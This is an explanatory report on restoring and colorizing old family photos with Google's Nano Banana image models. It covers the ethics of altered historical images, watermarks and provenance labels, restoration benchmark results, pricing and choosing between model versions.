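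Skin color is an especially serious problem. Riggs describes an 1863 portrait of Isaac and Rosa, two formerly enslaved children from New Orleans. Abolitionists sold the portrait to pay for schools. A version on Reddit cropped out the caption and gave Rosa white skin and blue eyes. Software can make similar changes without anyone intending them. According to The Conversation, the data scientist Samuel Goree converted a 1943 color photo of a Black woman working in an aircraft factory to grayscale and recolored it with DeOldify, an older AI tool. Her skin came out lighter than in the original. This test is fairer than most because the true colors were known, and Nano Banana 2's users could repeat it with any color portrait.

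The strongest objections come from Holocaust memorials. PetaPixel's *Auschwitz Museum Asks Facebook Page to Stop Making AI Pictures* (2025) reports that the Auschwitz Memorial objected after a Facebook page replaced a photo of Léon Gorfinkel, a Jewish boy killed at Auschwitz, with an AI portrait. The memorial said that altering the visual record distorts it whatever the intent. In an open letter, *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), the Dachau memorial site and other institutions warned that fabricated images lead people to doubt authentic documents. Repairing a crease in a wedding photo is far less serious than fabricating an image of a victim, but the case for leaving a photo unaltered is very strong when people may need it as evidence of a crime.

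Family historians also disagree about whether restored photos can serve as evidence. Allen lists "research clarity" among the benefits of restoration and writes that restored photos reveal faces, clothing and backgrounds that help confirm identities. A position statement in the Coalition for Responsible AI in Genealogy's *Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Genealogy* (2026) recommends treating modified images as illustrations and never using them to prove identity, time or place. The Coalition is right. A restored face may resemble a known relative only because the model generated the similar features, so any comparison should use the original scan.

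### Watermarks, credentials and captions

Google marks the output of the Nano Banana models in several ways, and each records something different.

Anyone can upload a picture to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made it. The app checks for the invisible SynthID watermark. People had used this check more than 20 million times by the launch of Nano Banana 2, according to Raisinghani. A positive result shows that Google's AI generated or edited the image, but not which parts changed or what the original looked like. A restored portrait can therefore give the same result whether the AI mended one scratch or invented the face.

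The Gemini app also puts a visible mark in the corner of the picture. Robart notes that people can easily remove it, which has caused some concern among genealogists.

Content Credentials are a record of where a file came from and how it was made or edited. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a different group from the genealogists' coalition. Google combines them with SynthID to show whether and how AI was used. Poynter compares the credentials to a nutrition label, because they describe what went into an image without proving that it is true. For example, they can show that an AI tool edited a portrait, but not whether the coat was really green. The record can also be lost when someone takes a screenshot or a website strips the file's metadata. Archives are starting to take an interest in the standard, and Murray and Sternfeld urge libraries,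 archives and museums to act on it in *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A restored copy needs a caption because readers of a printed family history can't use any of these checks except the visible mark, if it is still there. The Coalition for Responsible AI in Genealogy asks for a visible label in plain words and a citation of the original source. Genealogy Tip of the Day (2025) recommends placing the text at the bottom of the photo itself. This is safer than a note beside it, which is easily lost when someone copies the picture to another family tree. It is best to add the text in an ordinary photo editor, in a new strip below the picture so that it doesn't cover anything.

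The file name should also connect the copy to the scan. Robart adds the date of the restoration and the name of the original file. Al Tawil keeps a separate note of the model, the prompts and the parts that the user chose to reconstruct. The caption can be much shorter:

> Ruth and Samuel Hale, about 1912. Repaired and colored with Nano Banana 2 in June 2026. The coat's green comes from the surviving coat; all other colors are guesses. Original scan: hale_1912_scan.tif.

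## Whether restored photos keep the original details

Researchers have tested all three Nano Banana models and specialist restoration software on large sets of damaged or blurred images. A restored photo can look sharp and natural but have the wrong details, and most scoring methods detect only some of these errors.

### Why the sharpest photo may not be the most accurate

Suppose a photo is so blurred that a coat button is equally likely to have been dark, with a gray value of 50, or light, with a value of 150. Software that paints the button 100 is always wrong by 50 levels, so its squared error is 2,500. Software that picks either 50 or 150 is right half the time and wrong by 100 levels the other half, so its average squared error is 5,000.

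By that measure, medium gray is twice as good a guess, even though the button was certainly not that color. A photo full of such compromises looks smooth and blurry. Picking one of the two possible shades instead gives a crisp, believable button that is completely wrong half the time.

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that this conflict is general. They define distortion as the average difference between the restored images and the originals. Perceptual quality is how closely the restored images, as a group, match the statistics of real undamaged images. The best perceptual quality that any method can reach with a distortion of at most D is

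P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

where X is the original, X̂ is the restored image, Δ measures the difference between them, and E is the average. The term d measures how far apart the statistics of the two groups are, so lower is better and zero means that they are identical. P(D) falls as D rises. A method that has already reached this limit can therefore make its images more natural only by making them less accurate.

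The trade-off exists whichever measure of distortion is used. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) explains that optimizing for a distortion measure always produces artifacts in some images unless the software has enough information to reproduce the originals perfectly. The trade-off tends to be milder for measures that compare what the pictures show and not just their pixels. Blau and Michaeli worked through a simple case in which more noise made it more severe. This is a problem for old photos, which are often badly damaged.

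A better scan helps because it gives the software more information about the original. *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (Blau and Michaeli, 2019) reports a similar relationship for compressed files, where high perceptual quality generally requires either storing more data or accepting less accuracy.

This definition of perceptual quality applies to a group of images rather than a single portrait, so a program could score perfectly by replacing every unreadable face with some other believable face. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) connects the definition to generative AI, which learns what natural images look like in general. That knowledge helps a model draw a convincing mouth but doesn't show what a particular great-grandmother's mouth looked like.

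The theorem limits only the best possible methods. Most real software probably falls short of the limit, so a new model can still beat an older one on both accuracy and looks.

### What the scores measure

Researchers use full-reference metrics to measure fidelity. They usually take a clean photo, damage it on a computer, have a model restore it and compare the result with the clean version. The oldest of the common metrics is PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), measured in decibels (dB):

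PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the two images' pixel values. Higher PSNR is better. The formula also works in reverse, to give the typical error in gray levels:

typical error = 255 / 10^(PSNR/20)

Nano Banana 2 scored 22.54 dB in the main test described below, which means its typical error was about 19 levels on the scale from 0 to 255 (255 / 13.4). A score of 30 dB would mean a typical error of about 8 levels, and 40 dB about 2.6.

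Very different pictures can have the same PSNR. A copy that is 19 levels too dark everywhere scores about 22.5 dB, and most families would hardly mind. A copy that is perfect except for someone's face, which fills 5% of the area and has every pixel off by 85 levels, gets the same score even though the restoration has failed.

SSIM (structural similarity) compares small patches of the two images, x and y:

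SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is its variance (a measure of contrast), σₓᵧ measures how well the two patterns match, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. If a patch with an average brightness of 120 becomes 19 levels darker but keeps its pattern, its SSIM is still about 0.985. SSIM therefore penalizes a change in brightness much less than PSNR does.

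LPIPS passes both images through a neural network trained to recognize things in pictures and compares the network's internal responses. A lower score means the images are more similar. LPIPS penalizes small shifts in texture less than PSNR does, but it doesn't measure whether a relative would recognize the face.

No-reference metrics score the restored image alone, so they can't detect that a sharp, well-lit face belongs to the wrong person. MUSIQ and MANIQA are neural networks trained on people's ratings of image quality. CLIP-IQA compares how well an image matches phrases such as "good photo" and "bad photo".

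The metrics also aren't very good at predicting what people like. *How far have we gone in Generative Image Restoration?* (Yin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared their scores with human ratings of restored images. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking as people's and 0 means no relationship, MANIQA scored 0.36, MUSIQ 0.38 and CLIP-IQA 0.39. A metric that the team trained on its own ratings scored 0.66.

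### The first Nano Banana on old photos

Yin and colleagues collected 354 images and had 20 models restore each one. They degraded 147 of the images themselves, and the other 207, which include old photos and frames of old film, already had real defects. The team recruited 56 raters from the digital art industry to score detail, sharpness, semantics and overall quality separately. For the semantics score, the raters judged whether objects had the right structure and were consistent with the damaged input, which is a direct measure of one aspect of fidelity.

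The first Nano Banana came 19th of 20 models, with an average overall score of 1.40 out of 4. It came 16th when the researchers ranked the models on each image and averaged the ranks. HYPIR, a specialist restoration model, came first with an average score of 2.78. Raters gave 0 to a completely unacceptable result and 4 to a fully satisfactory one, and the researchers treat 2 as the threshold for an acceptable image.

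| Type of image | First Nano Banana | HYPIR |
|---|---|---|
| Old black-and-white photos | 1.81 | 2.79 |
| Old color photos | 1.29 | 2.90 |
| Old film | 1.00 | 2.68 |
| Large faces | 1.71 | 3.07 |
| Small faces | 0.78 | 2.78 |
| Crowds | 0.20 | 2.40 |
| Text | 2.00 | 2.56 |

These scores are much worse than the admiring user reports suggest, perhaps partly because few people publish a restoration that left the photo blurry. Yin and colleagues found that the two general image generators in the test, Nano Banana and FLUX, mostly added too little detail and often left blur and noise behind. They also sometimes changed the content. In the published examples, a cat gains whiskers, a person's shoes change position and a face no longer looks like the same person.

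The prompt may have hurt the results a little, since it asked for sharper details and a natural appearance but didn't tell the model to preserve the content. The team tried several other prompts, including one that forbade any change to identity or expression, and saw only minor differences in overall quality.

### Nano Banana 2 against four specialist models

*Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?*, by Sun, Yin and Dong, tested the newer model on images from the same collection in April 2026. The images covered 13 kinds of scene, from faces and hands to fabric and text, and seven kinds of damage. The damage included old film and old photos in both black and white and color. Every image was 1,024 pixels square.

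The four other models were HYPIR, PiSA-SR, TSD-SR and DiffBIR, which ranked in the top four in the earlier study. Dong helped develop HYPIR and DiffBIR, but the results don't suggest favoritism, since Nano Banana 2 scored better than both on every full-reference metric.

| Model | PSNR, dB (higher is better) | SSIM (higher) | LPIPS (lower) | MUSIQ (higher) | MANIQA (higher) | CLIP-IQA (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
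| Nano Banana 2 | 22.54 | 0.649 | 0.222 | 68.8 | 0.394 | 0.676 |
| PiSA-SR | 22.74 | 0.633 | 0.237 | 71.3 | 0.468 | 0.681 |
| DiffBIR | 21.86 | 0.602 | 0.273 | 70.0 | 0.478 | 0.685 |
| TSD-SR | 21.44 | 0.599 | 0.232 | 72.1 | 0.479 | 0.708 |
| HYPIR | 21.31 | 0.622 | 0.240 | 67.1 | 0.407 | 0.582 |

Nano Banana 2 was best on SSIM and LPIPS. It was second on PSNR, with a typical error of 19.0 levels against 18.6 for PiSA-SR. It came fourth on MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA and last on MANIQA. The team also asked 20 people to rate the five models' versions of 20 images from 0 to 5, and Nano Banana 2 had the highest average rating.

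This is a big change from the first Nano Banana, which finished far behind the same four rivals. The two studies used different raters and not quite the same images, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but such a reversal is hard to explain by chance.

Sun and colleagues conclude that Nano Banana 2 is better at making photos attractive than at restoring them faithfully, even though it did well on the metrics for fidelity and badly on the ones for looks. They based this on inspecting the images, where they saw shifted colors, altered backgrounds, overly dense hair and invented textures. They argue that the full-reference metrics aren't sensitive enough to such faults.

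Both findings can be right because PSNR and SSIM depend mostly on large shapes and brightness, which a model can reproduce well while inventing a small detail such as an eyebrow. The four specialist systems aren't a perfect standard either, because they also use generative AI and can invent detail. The paper's supplement shows cases in which Nano Banana 2 invented less than they did.

### What the test can't show about old photos

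The full-reference scores don't directly cover old photos, and the paper doesn't publish separate scores for them. It gives only no-reference scores for old film, as it does for motion blur and surveillance footage, because nobody has an undamaged copy of the film to compare with the restored frames.

The images with a known correct version appear to be those Yin and colleagues degraded with blur, noise, resizing and JPEG compression. They used milder settings than the standard procedure so that the images would remain recognizable. This damage resembles a poor digital copy more than a cracked print, so a model could do well on it and still fail to repair a tear across a face or a stain over a mouth.

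For family photos, the most encouraging scores are on small faces, but replacing a small face hardly affects the score because it takes up so few of the pixels being averaged. Nano Banana 2 scored 23.8 dB in this category and PiSA-SR, the next best, scored 22.5 dB, which correspond to typical errors of about 16 and 19 levels. Small faces are also among the cases where Sun and colleagues found severe changes particularly common.

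The raters' vote is weak evidence of fidelity because they were asked about "overall visual quality". In one of the published examples, Nano Banana 2 added a person who wasn't in the original. The raters still gave the picture an average of 2.8, second of the five versions, behind HYPIR's 3.05. In another example, an aerial view, Nano Banana 2 won by 4.3 to 3.5 despite visible color errors.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend scoring several qualities separately. The earlier study had already done this, and Yin and Dong worked on both studies. Reusing the earlier study's semantics scale would have given much better evidence about whether Nano Banana 2 keeps a photo's content.

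### What a fidelity instruction does

Before the main comparison, Sun and colleagues tried 12 prompts on 35 images. Half the prompts asked the model to preserve the original, for example by "keeping their identity unchanged" when the picture included people. The table gives the average for each group of three prompts.

| Prompts | PSNR, dB | SSIM | LPIPS | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, without a fidelity instruction | 22.52 | 0.662 | 0.228 | 69.3 |
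| Short, with one | 23.15 | 0.669 | 0.216 | 67.3 |
| Long, without one | 22.95 | 0.668 | 0.222 | 69.4 |
| Long, with one | 22.86 | 0.666 | 0.221 | 68.0 |

The fidelity instruction raised the average PSNR of the short prompts by 0.63 dB, which reduces the typical error from about 19.1 levels to 17.7. It lowered the average for the long prompts by 0.09 dB. The paper recommends concise prompts with an explicit fidelity instruction. However, each group had only three prompts, so one unusual prompt can change the result. The three long prompts with the instruction ranged from 22.27 to 23.28 dB, a wider spread than the gaps between the groups.

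The wording about color may explain some of this. The two prompts with the lowest PSNR were the only ones that asked for improved or enhanced colors without also asking for natural or faithful colors. One of them was in the group of long prompts with a fidelity instruction, which would otherwise have averaged 23.15 dB, the same as the best group. The five prompts that didn't mention color all scored above 23 dB. A pattern in 12 prompts isn't proof, but leaving color out of a repair request is an easy precaution.

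One of these two prompts, a request for "a clean and detailed photograph" with better sharpness and colors, also shows the trade-off between looks and fidelity. Of all 12 prompts, it scored best on all three no-reference metrics and worst on all three full-reference metrics.

There is better evidence that a fidelity instruction prevents severe changes, such as an added object or a badly distorted shape. Sun and colleagues tested six prompts with the instruction and six without it, each on the 35 images. They counted an average of 0.5 severe cases per prompt with the instruction and 2 without it, or about 3 and 12 cases per 210 images. In one case the model added shapes like flames, and in another it colored a black-and-white picture without being asked.

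The numbers are small, and the same few difficult images may account for many of the cases. Still, a fourfold reduction is worth one extra sentence in a prompt. At the remaining rate of about 1 image in 70, someone restoring a dozen photos may never see a severe change, but an archive restoring thousands would see many. This rate doesn't include smaller errors, such as a slightly different nose.

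Nano Banana 2 might have ranked first on PSNR with a different prompt. For the main comparison, the team used the fidelity prompt with the lowest PSNR of the six tested, which asked for enhanced colors. The best of the six had scored 1.1 dB higher in the preliminary test, and Nano Banana 2 trailed PiSA-SR by only 0.2 dB in the main comparison. The two tests didn't use all the same images, so this is a guess, but the published ranking probably understates what Nano Banana 2 can do with a good prompt.

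### Whether the same photo comes out the same way twice

Sun and colleagues also ran four of the prompts three times on each image and concluded that the model is mostly stable. They used the Friedman test, which ranks the three runs on each photo from 1 to 3 and adds up each run's ranks to get R₁, R₂ and R₃. For n photos, the test statistic is

Q = (R₁² + R₂² + R₃²) / n − 12n

A large Q means that one run tends to score higher than another across the photos. Of the 24 tests, one for each combination of prompt and metric, only 2 showed a significant difference, and chance alone would produce about one.

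But the test doesn't measure whether a single photo comes out the same each time. These made-up PSNR scores show why:

| Photo | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 22 | 18 |
| B | 18 | 26 | 22 |
| C | 22 | 18 | 26 |

Every photo varies widely, with a typical error ranging from 13 to 32 levels. But each run comes first, second and third once, so all three rank totals are 6 and Q is 108/3 − 36 = 0. The Friedman test would therefore show no difference between the runs. This is to be expected when the runs have the same setup, because there is no reason for the second to be better than the first.

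In the paper's own examples, repeated runs on difficult images changed the main object's color, size or structure. Measuring how much the three results for each photo differ would show how common these changes are.

The published values of Q imply that only 21 of the 35 test images had a correct version. Because the rank totals are whole numbers, Q must be a multiple of 1/n, and its values are multiples of 1/35 for the no-reference metrics but 1/21 for the full-reference metrics. The PSNR differences between prompts therefore come from a very small sample.

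If three runs on the same scan produce three different brooches, the scan probably doesn't show the brooch clearly enough to restore it. Matching results are less informative, because the model may produce the same wrong brooch every time.

### Nano Banana Pro on 14 tasks

The evidence on Pro looks much worse at first. *Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?* (Zuo, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 14 tasks and 40 sets of images. The tasks include enlarging small pictures and removing blur, noise, haze, rain, shadows and reflections, but not repairing old photos. Pro received one fixed prompt for each task, while many of the competing models had been trained specifically for that task.

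| Task | Image set | Pro, PSNR (typical error) | Best specialist, PSNR (typical error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging | RealSR | 23.6 dB (17 levels) | 26.4 dB (12 levels) |
| Removing motion blur | GoPro | 21.4 dB (22 levels) | 33.3 dB (5 levels) |
| Correcting focus | DPDD | 20.2 dB (25 levels) | 26.3 dB (12 levels) |
| Removing artificial noise | Kodak24 | 20.0 dB (25 levels) | 27.5 dB (11 levels) |
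| Removing real camera noise | PolyU | 22.8 dB (18 levels) | 37.7 dB (3 levels) |

Some of this gap comes mainly from how the pictures line up, rather than from their content. When Pro enlarged pictures, it sometimes added invented scenery around the edges, which made everything else slightly smaller. If this makes the view 2% wider in a picture 1,000 pixels across, objects near the sides move by about 10 pixels. PSNR may then compare an eye with a cheek, which lowers the score even if Pro drew both perfectly. The team also had to resize many of Pro's outputs to match the originals, which can lower the score further.

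The denoising test also favored Pro, because when an output was unrelated to the input or still noisy, the researchers reran the request until they got a valid one. The scores therefore reflect Pro's successful attempts, and a user who tries only once could get a worse result.

Other errors clearly changed the content. Pro turned a blurred "GE CANADA" into a slightly sharper "OE CANADA" and changed the size of a red vehicle in the background of another picture. It gave pedestrians sharp faces that no longer matched their real ones, and it added a hand while removing a shadow. In hazy scenes, it often replaced an overcast sky with a vivid blue one. It usually restored partly legible text well, including a "SEPHORA" sign, but it turned badly blurred Chinese characters into crisp, wrong ones.

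This last pattern matters for old photos with shop signs or handwritten captions, because readers can at least see that a blurred letter is uncertain.

Zuo and colleagues argue that PSNR and SSIM are unfair to generative models. Several reconstructions of a badly damaged area may be equally plausible, but only the one that matches the reference image scores well. Reference images can also be noisy or dull, so a model loses points for improving on them. In one example, Pro's lettering was more legible than the original's.

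This argument works well for grass or stone, where nobody cares about the position of each blade or grain, but not for a face. Many faces might fit a blurred portrait, and only one of them belonged to the person in it. For the same reason, I disagree with the paper when it lists old photo restoration, alongside artistic enlargement, as a use for which Pro is "highly suitable". Pro does suit someone who wants a picture for the wall, but a family historian needs fidelity as much as some of the users the paper warns against relying on Pro.

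### Why the two papers don't rank Pro against Nano Banana 2

DiffBIR is the only specialist in both the main comparison of Nano Banana 2 and the enlargement tests of Pro, so it is tempting to use it to combine the two papers.

| Test | Nano Banana model's PSNR | DiffBIR's PSNR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2, mixed damage | 22.54 | 21.86 | +0.69 |
| Pro, enlarging (RealSR) | 23.56 | 24.75 | −1.19 |
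| Pro, enlarging (DRealSR) | 23.97 | 26.71 | −2.74 |
| Pro, enlarging (DIV2K) | 20.29 | 23.64 | −3.35 |

Nano Banana 2 beat DiffBIR and Pro lost to it three times, but this doesn't establish that Nano Banana 2 is the more faithful model, because the tests used different images and prompts. Pro's deficit varies by more than 2 dB between image sets, which shows how much the result depends on the pictures. Zuo and colleagues gave Pro small images to enlarge, while Sun and colleagues gave Nano Banana 2 images that were already 1,024 pixels square. A square input of that size also leaves less room for the changes in shape and framing that hurt Pro's scores.

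The results also depend on the metric. On LPIPS, which is less sensitive to small shifts, Pro beat DiffBIR on two of the three sets. A fair comparison of the two Nano Banana models would use the same images, prompts, output size and scoring method for both.

### What happens after many copies

In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly errors build up when each edit starts from the last result. They asked Nano Banana Pro for "an exact replica of the provided image, with no alterations", then gave it the result with the same request, and continued for 100 steps. Including runs with varied prompts and settings, they produced 28,000 images at a cost of more than $4,000.

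The damage was obvious after about 5 to 10 steps. Noise spread across the pictures, textures became distorted and some images turned greenish. A cartoon character's eyes went from four colors to two within a few steps. Asking the model to remove noise at every step didn't help, and neither did keeping all the edits in one conversation. When the team asked it to add an apple to a table at each step, the background also deteriorated even though the request didn't involve it, which is further evidence that the model redraws the whole picture.

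Even the first copy was usually inexact, because Pro almost always cropped the picture. At the 4K setting, for example, a 5,632 by 3,072 image lost 64 rows of pixels.

Automatic quality checks mostly missed the damage. Tang and colleagues tried 23 no-reference metrics, including MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA, and 21 gave at least some of the degraded images better scores than the early copies. One image's score on BRISQUE, an older metric where lower is better, improved from 34.1 when clean to −9.8 after 20 copies, when the picture was full of noise. The model wasn't a good judge either, as its reasoning summaries first mentioned noise or other defects between steps 20 and 37 on average, depending on the picture.

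In a shorter test, Nano Banana 2 made 20 copies without reasoning. The copies also degraded, but in a different way, with wrinkles that followed the outlines of objects. The higher thinking level might give different results.

All the starting images were AI-generated and none showed a realistic human face, so the number of edits before damage becomes obvious may differ for a scanned portrait. The usual method uses one edit for repair and one for color, far fewer than it took for damage to become obvious in these images. Someone who keeps asking for small corrections to the latest version could reach that number in an afternoon.

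## Choosing a version for each task

When two versions do a job about equally well, as Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro do with ordinary text, the choice depends on price, speed and availability. Google later added Nano Banana 2 Lite in June 2026, Nano Banana 2.1 in October and Nano Banana 3 on 8 December.

### Prices, speed and limits

These are Google's list prices for developers, in US dollars per square image. Gemini app users have a usage limit that depends on their subscription, rather than paying per image.

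| | First Nano Banana | Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 px | not offered | $0.045 | not offered |
| 1K | $0.039 | $0.067 | $0.134 |
| 2K | not offered | $0.101 | $0.134 |
| 4K | not offered | $0.151 | $0.24 |
| Date of prices | August 2026 | May 2026 | November 2025 |
| Time per image | no comparable figure | 4 to 6 seconds | about 16 to 24 seconds |
| Reference images | 3 recommended | up to 14 | up to 14 |
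| Status in the API | shutdown scheduled for 2 October 2026 | deprecated on 6 October 2026, no shutdown date | generally available since 28 May 2026 |

Staniul (2026) gives the first model's price in *Nano Banana API Pricing (2026)*, and *Nano Banana Pro API Pricing Per Image* gives Pro's 1K price. The Rogue Marketing (2026) lists May prices for Nano Banana 2 that match Google's launch prices. It also calls the model three times cheaper than Pro at 1K, but Pro's price of $0.134 is only twice Nano Banana 2's $0.067.

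Pro's speed is an estimate. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* reports that Nano Banana 2 takes four to six seconds and is around four times faster than Pro. It doesn't give separate times for 1K and 4K.

Reference images are pictures that the user supplies with the prompt, such as a logo or a product photo. To help repair a damaged photo, a family could supply clear portraits of the person in it. The repaired face would then come partly from those portraits, which may have been taken decades apart, so the caption should mention them.

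### What a poster in five languages costs

Suppose the library wants its book-sale poster in five languages and allows three attempts at each, which makes 15 images.

| | Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 15 images at 1K | $1.01 | $2.01 |
| 15 images at 4K | $2.27 | $3.60 |

Google charges half price for batch requests, which it processes later. A 1K image from Pro costs $0.067 in a batch, the same as one from Nano Banana 2 at the normal rate.

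Proofreading probably costs more than the images. If an attempt is usable with probability p, the average cost of getting one usable image is

C = (price + cost of checking) / p

If checking each poster takes $1 of someone's time and 60% of Nano Banana 2's posters are usable, each usable 1K poster costs ($1 + $0.067) / 0.6, or about $1.78. Pro would match that if about 64% of its posters were usable. Without the cost of checking, Pro would have to succeed twice as often as Nano Banana 2 to match its cost per usable poster.

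A small advantage in accuracy is therefore enough to justify Pro, but there is good evidence of such an advantage only for difficult requests.

### The leaderboards at launch

Arena.ai and Artificial Analysis run public leaderboards based on votes between pairs of images. The table gives the scores that *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* reported soon after launch, and the share of votes Nano Banana 2 would win against Pro if the scores follow the conventional Elo scale.

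| Leaderboard | Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana Pro | GPT Image 1.5 | Nano Banana 2's share against Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena.ai, new images | 1,280 | 1,238 | 1,248 | 56% |
| Arena.ai, editing | 1,401, with web search | 1,398 | 1,407 | 50% |
| Artificial Analysis, new images | 1,264 | 1,220 | 1,268 | 56% |
| Artificial Analysis, editing | 1,233 | 1,250 | 1,268 | 48% |

Nano Banana 2 was somewhat more popular than Pro for new images and about level with it for editing. Its editing score on Arena.ai was preliminary, based on only around 3,000 votes. The margin of error was roughly 12 points either way at best, so the order of the top three for editing means little.

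An overall score can also hide a large difference on one task. If a tenth of the requests involved text, Pro won 80% of those votes, and the two models tied on everything else, Pro would win 53% of all votes and lead the overall score by only 21 points. For someone who only edits text, the lead would be about 240 points.

Google's own scores show a milder version of this. In Google DeepMind's June model card, Nano Banana 2 leads Pro by just 8 points for general editing and by 37 when the user marks the change with a doodle, but it trails by 32 when the request combines several characters. None of these scores measures fidelity.

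The launch leaderboards are also out of date. By June, an OpenAI model, presumably GPT Image 2 at a low quality setting, had 1,122 points for general editing in Google's card, against 1,062 for Nano Banana 2. OpenAI has since released newer image models. Anyone consulting a leaderboard now should check the version and settings for each row, and the number of votes.

### Nano Banana 2 Lite

Lite came out on 30 June 2026. According to a review by the design company Kittl, it makes a 1K image in about four seconds for $0.034, and Google recommends it as the replacement for the first Nano Banana. Kittl found that Lite produces legible text but edits less well than Nano Banana 2 or Pro.

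Google's raters came to a similar view. With thinking on, Lite's scores in the June card imply it would win about 39% of votes against Nano Banana 2 for general editing and 30% for text editing. Against the first Nano Banana, it would win about 69% for text editing, so it is an improvement for anyone who used that model for signs and labels.

Google doesn't publish a score for how well each version preserves the parts of an image that the user didn't ask to change. The closest test covers edits to an object or its surroundings. Lite would win about 44% of votes against Nano Banana 2 on that test, but raters may have looked mostly at the requested change.

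Nano Banana 2 matches Lite's price of $0.034 per 1K image when images are generated in a batch, so Lite makes sense mainly for people who need many simple images immediately. Lite's 1K limit makes it a poor choice for small print or a large scan.

### Nano Banana 2.1

Google released Nano Banana 2.1 on 6 October 2026 as an update to Nano Banana 2. Google says in its changelog that the update keeps the speed and cost efficiency of a Flash model and significantly improves text rendering, prompt adherence and character consistency over several edits. Google also says it makes better wide and panoramic images, which could help with a long banner. The changelog gives no scores for these claims.

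Google says 2.1 makes fewer unrequested changes, which would be especially useful for translation and repair, but none of the benchmark results described earlier covers this version. It is probably at least as good as Nano Banana 2 on average, though it may not be better at every task. Nano Banana 2 itself scored much lower than the first Nano Banana at drawing actions in the *GEMS* comparison.

### Nano Banana 3

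*Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images* (Alessio and Segaran, 2026) calls the newest version Google's most precise image model. The user selects an object by tapping it, scribbling on it or describing it, and the model finds the object's edges. *Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image editing, transparent backgrounds* (Keverenge, 2026) reports Google's claim that people can then edit that object without changing the rest of the picture. One example is rewriting a poster's headline without disturbing the layout.

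If this is true, it removes one of the worst problems with the earlier versions. You can easily check this by changing one word on a poster and comparing the original with the edited image in "Difference" mode, as with a colored photo. A faint, even speckle may come from the SynthID watermark or file compression, but the outline of a face or a letter outside the edited area means the model redrew it.

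Nano Banana 3 can also split a flat picture into background, object and text layers. When someone moves an object, the model fills in what was behind it. That is fine for an advertisement, but in a family portrait the newly exposed wall or dress would be invented.

For text, the most promising feature may be layered SVG files, which store shapes and text as instructions instead of pixels. According to Keverenge, users can rewrite the words in such a file without generating the image again. This is much like typing in a design program, so a correction can't introduce a malformed letter or change the background. Developers can get these files through the Gemini API, and other users through Flow, Google's app for making images and video.

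Google also promises better text rendering and translation. In its announcement for Flow, Google (2026) lists "crisp text", consistency over several edits and support for up to 14 reference images, though these are the company's claims rather than measured results.

Nano Banana 3 may be less suitable for small print because it generates images at 1K or 2K and then enlarges them to 4K or 8K, whereas Nano Banana 2, 2.1 and Pro offer 4K generation. Enlarging the image gives each letter more pixels but normally doesn't correct a wrong letter. It is unknown whether this makes Nano Banana 3 worse at dense text in practice.

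The independent evidence is a day old. *连夜实测Nano Banana 3* (2026), an overnight test by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, covered product photography, game scenes, traditional art and complex Chinese layouts. The reviewers thought the overall image quality was still behind ChatGPT Images 2.6, but the editing impressed them and sometimes felt like using Photoshop inside Gemini. These are one team's impressions of a new product, and the test doesn't measure spelling or changes outside the edited area.

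### Whether Nano Banana 2 is still available

Google's *Gemini deprecations* defines a deprecation as the announcement that support for a model is ending and that a shutdown will follow in the near future. After the shutdown, the model no longer works.

Nano Banana 2 is deprecated but apparently not shut down. In its 6 October changelog entry, Google told developers to move to 2.1 but gave no shutdown date. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies Google's notices, has no shutdown notice for Nano Banana 2 between 27 October and 3 December.

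Google's final notice before it retires Nano Banana 2 could be short. It gave developers four weeks to leave the model's preview version and nine weeks to leave Imagen 4. Sometimes it redirects requests to another model instead, as in October, when it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google hasn't announced a redirect for Nano Banana 2, but if it introduced one, a program could request that model and receive an image from another. An archive that records which model repaired a photo should also record the date.

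Google has probably shut down the first Nano Banana. Digital Matters' *Gemini Shutdown Dates This Fall* (2026) gave 2 October as its last day, although Google's changelog has no entry confirming this.

Google chooses the default model in the Gemini app. Nano Banana 3 began rolling out there on 8 December and is open to all users aged 18 and older. Anyone who wants Nano Banana 2 therefore needs the API or another company's app that still offers it. Google Pics gained layer-based editing the same day, so an image made there later in December may no longer come from Nano Banana 2.1.

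### Recommendations by task

These recommendations are for people who can choose the model. They rely partly on the test results in earlier sections. The last column lists what nobody has shown yet.

| Task | Version to try first | Reason | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | Nano Banana 2.1 at 1K or 2K | Nano Banana 2 was about equal to Pro on ordinary text at a lower price, and 2.1 is its replacement | Word accuracy of 2.1 and 3 |
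| Dense text | Pro at 4K | It did best of the three older models on the hardest prompts | A comparison of Pro with 2.1 and 3 on the same pages |
| Translation | Nano Banana 2.1, with an approved translation in the prompt | Nano Banana 2 led a 12-language test of editing supplied text | A test of 2 or any later version on the whole job |
| Repair | Nano Banana 2, or 2.1 if it is unavailable | Nano Banana 2 did well against specialist software on scores for fidelity | Tests on torn or stained photos with a known original |
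| Color | Nano Banana 2.1, keeping only the color from its output | No version has shown that its colors are more accurate, so there is little reason to pay for Pro | Tests on photos with known colors |

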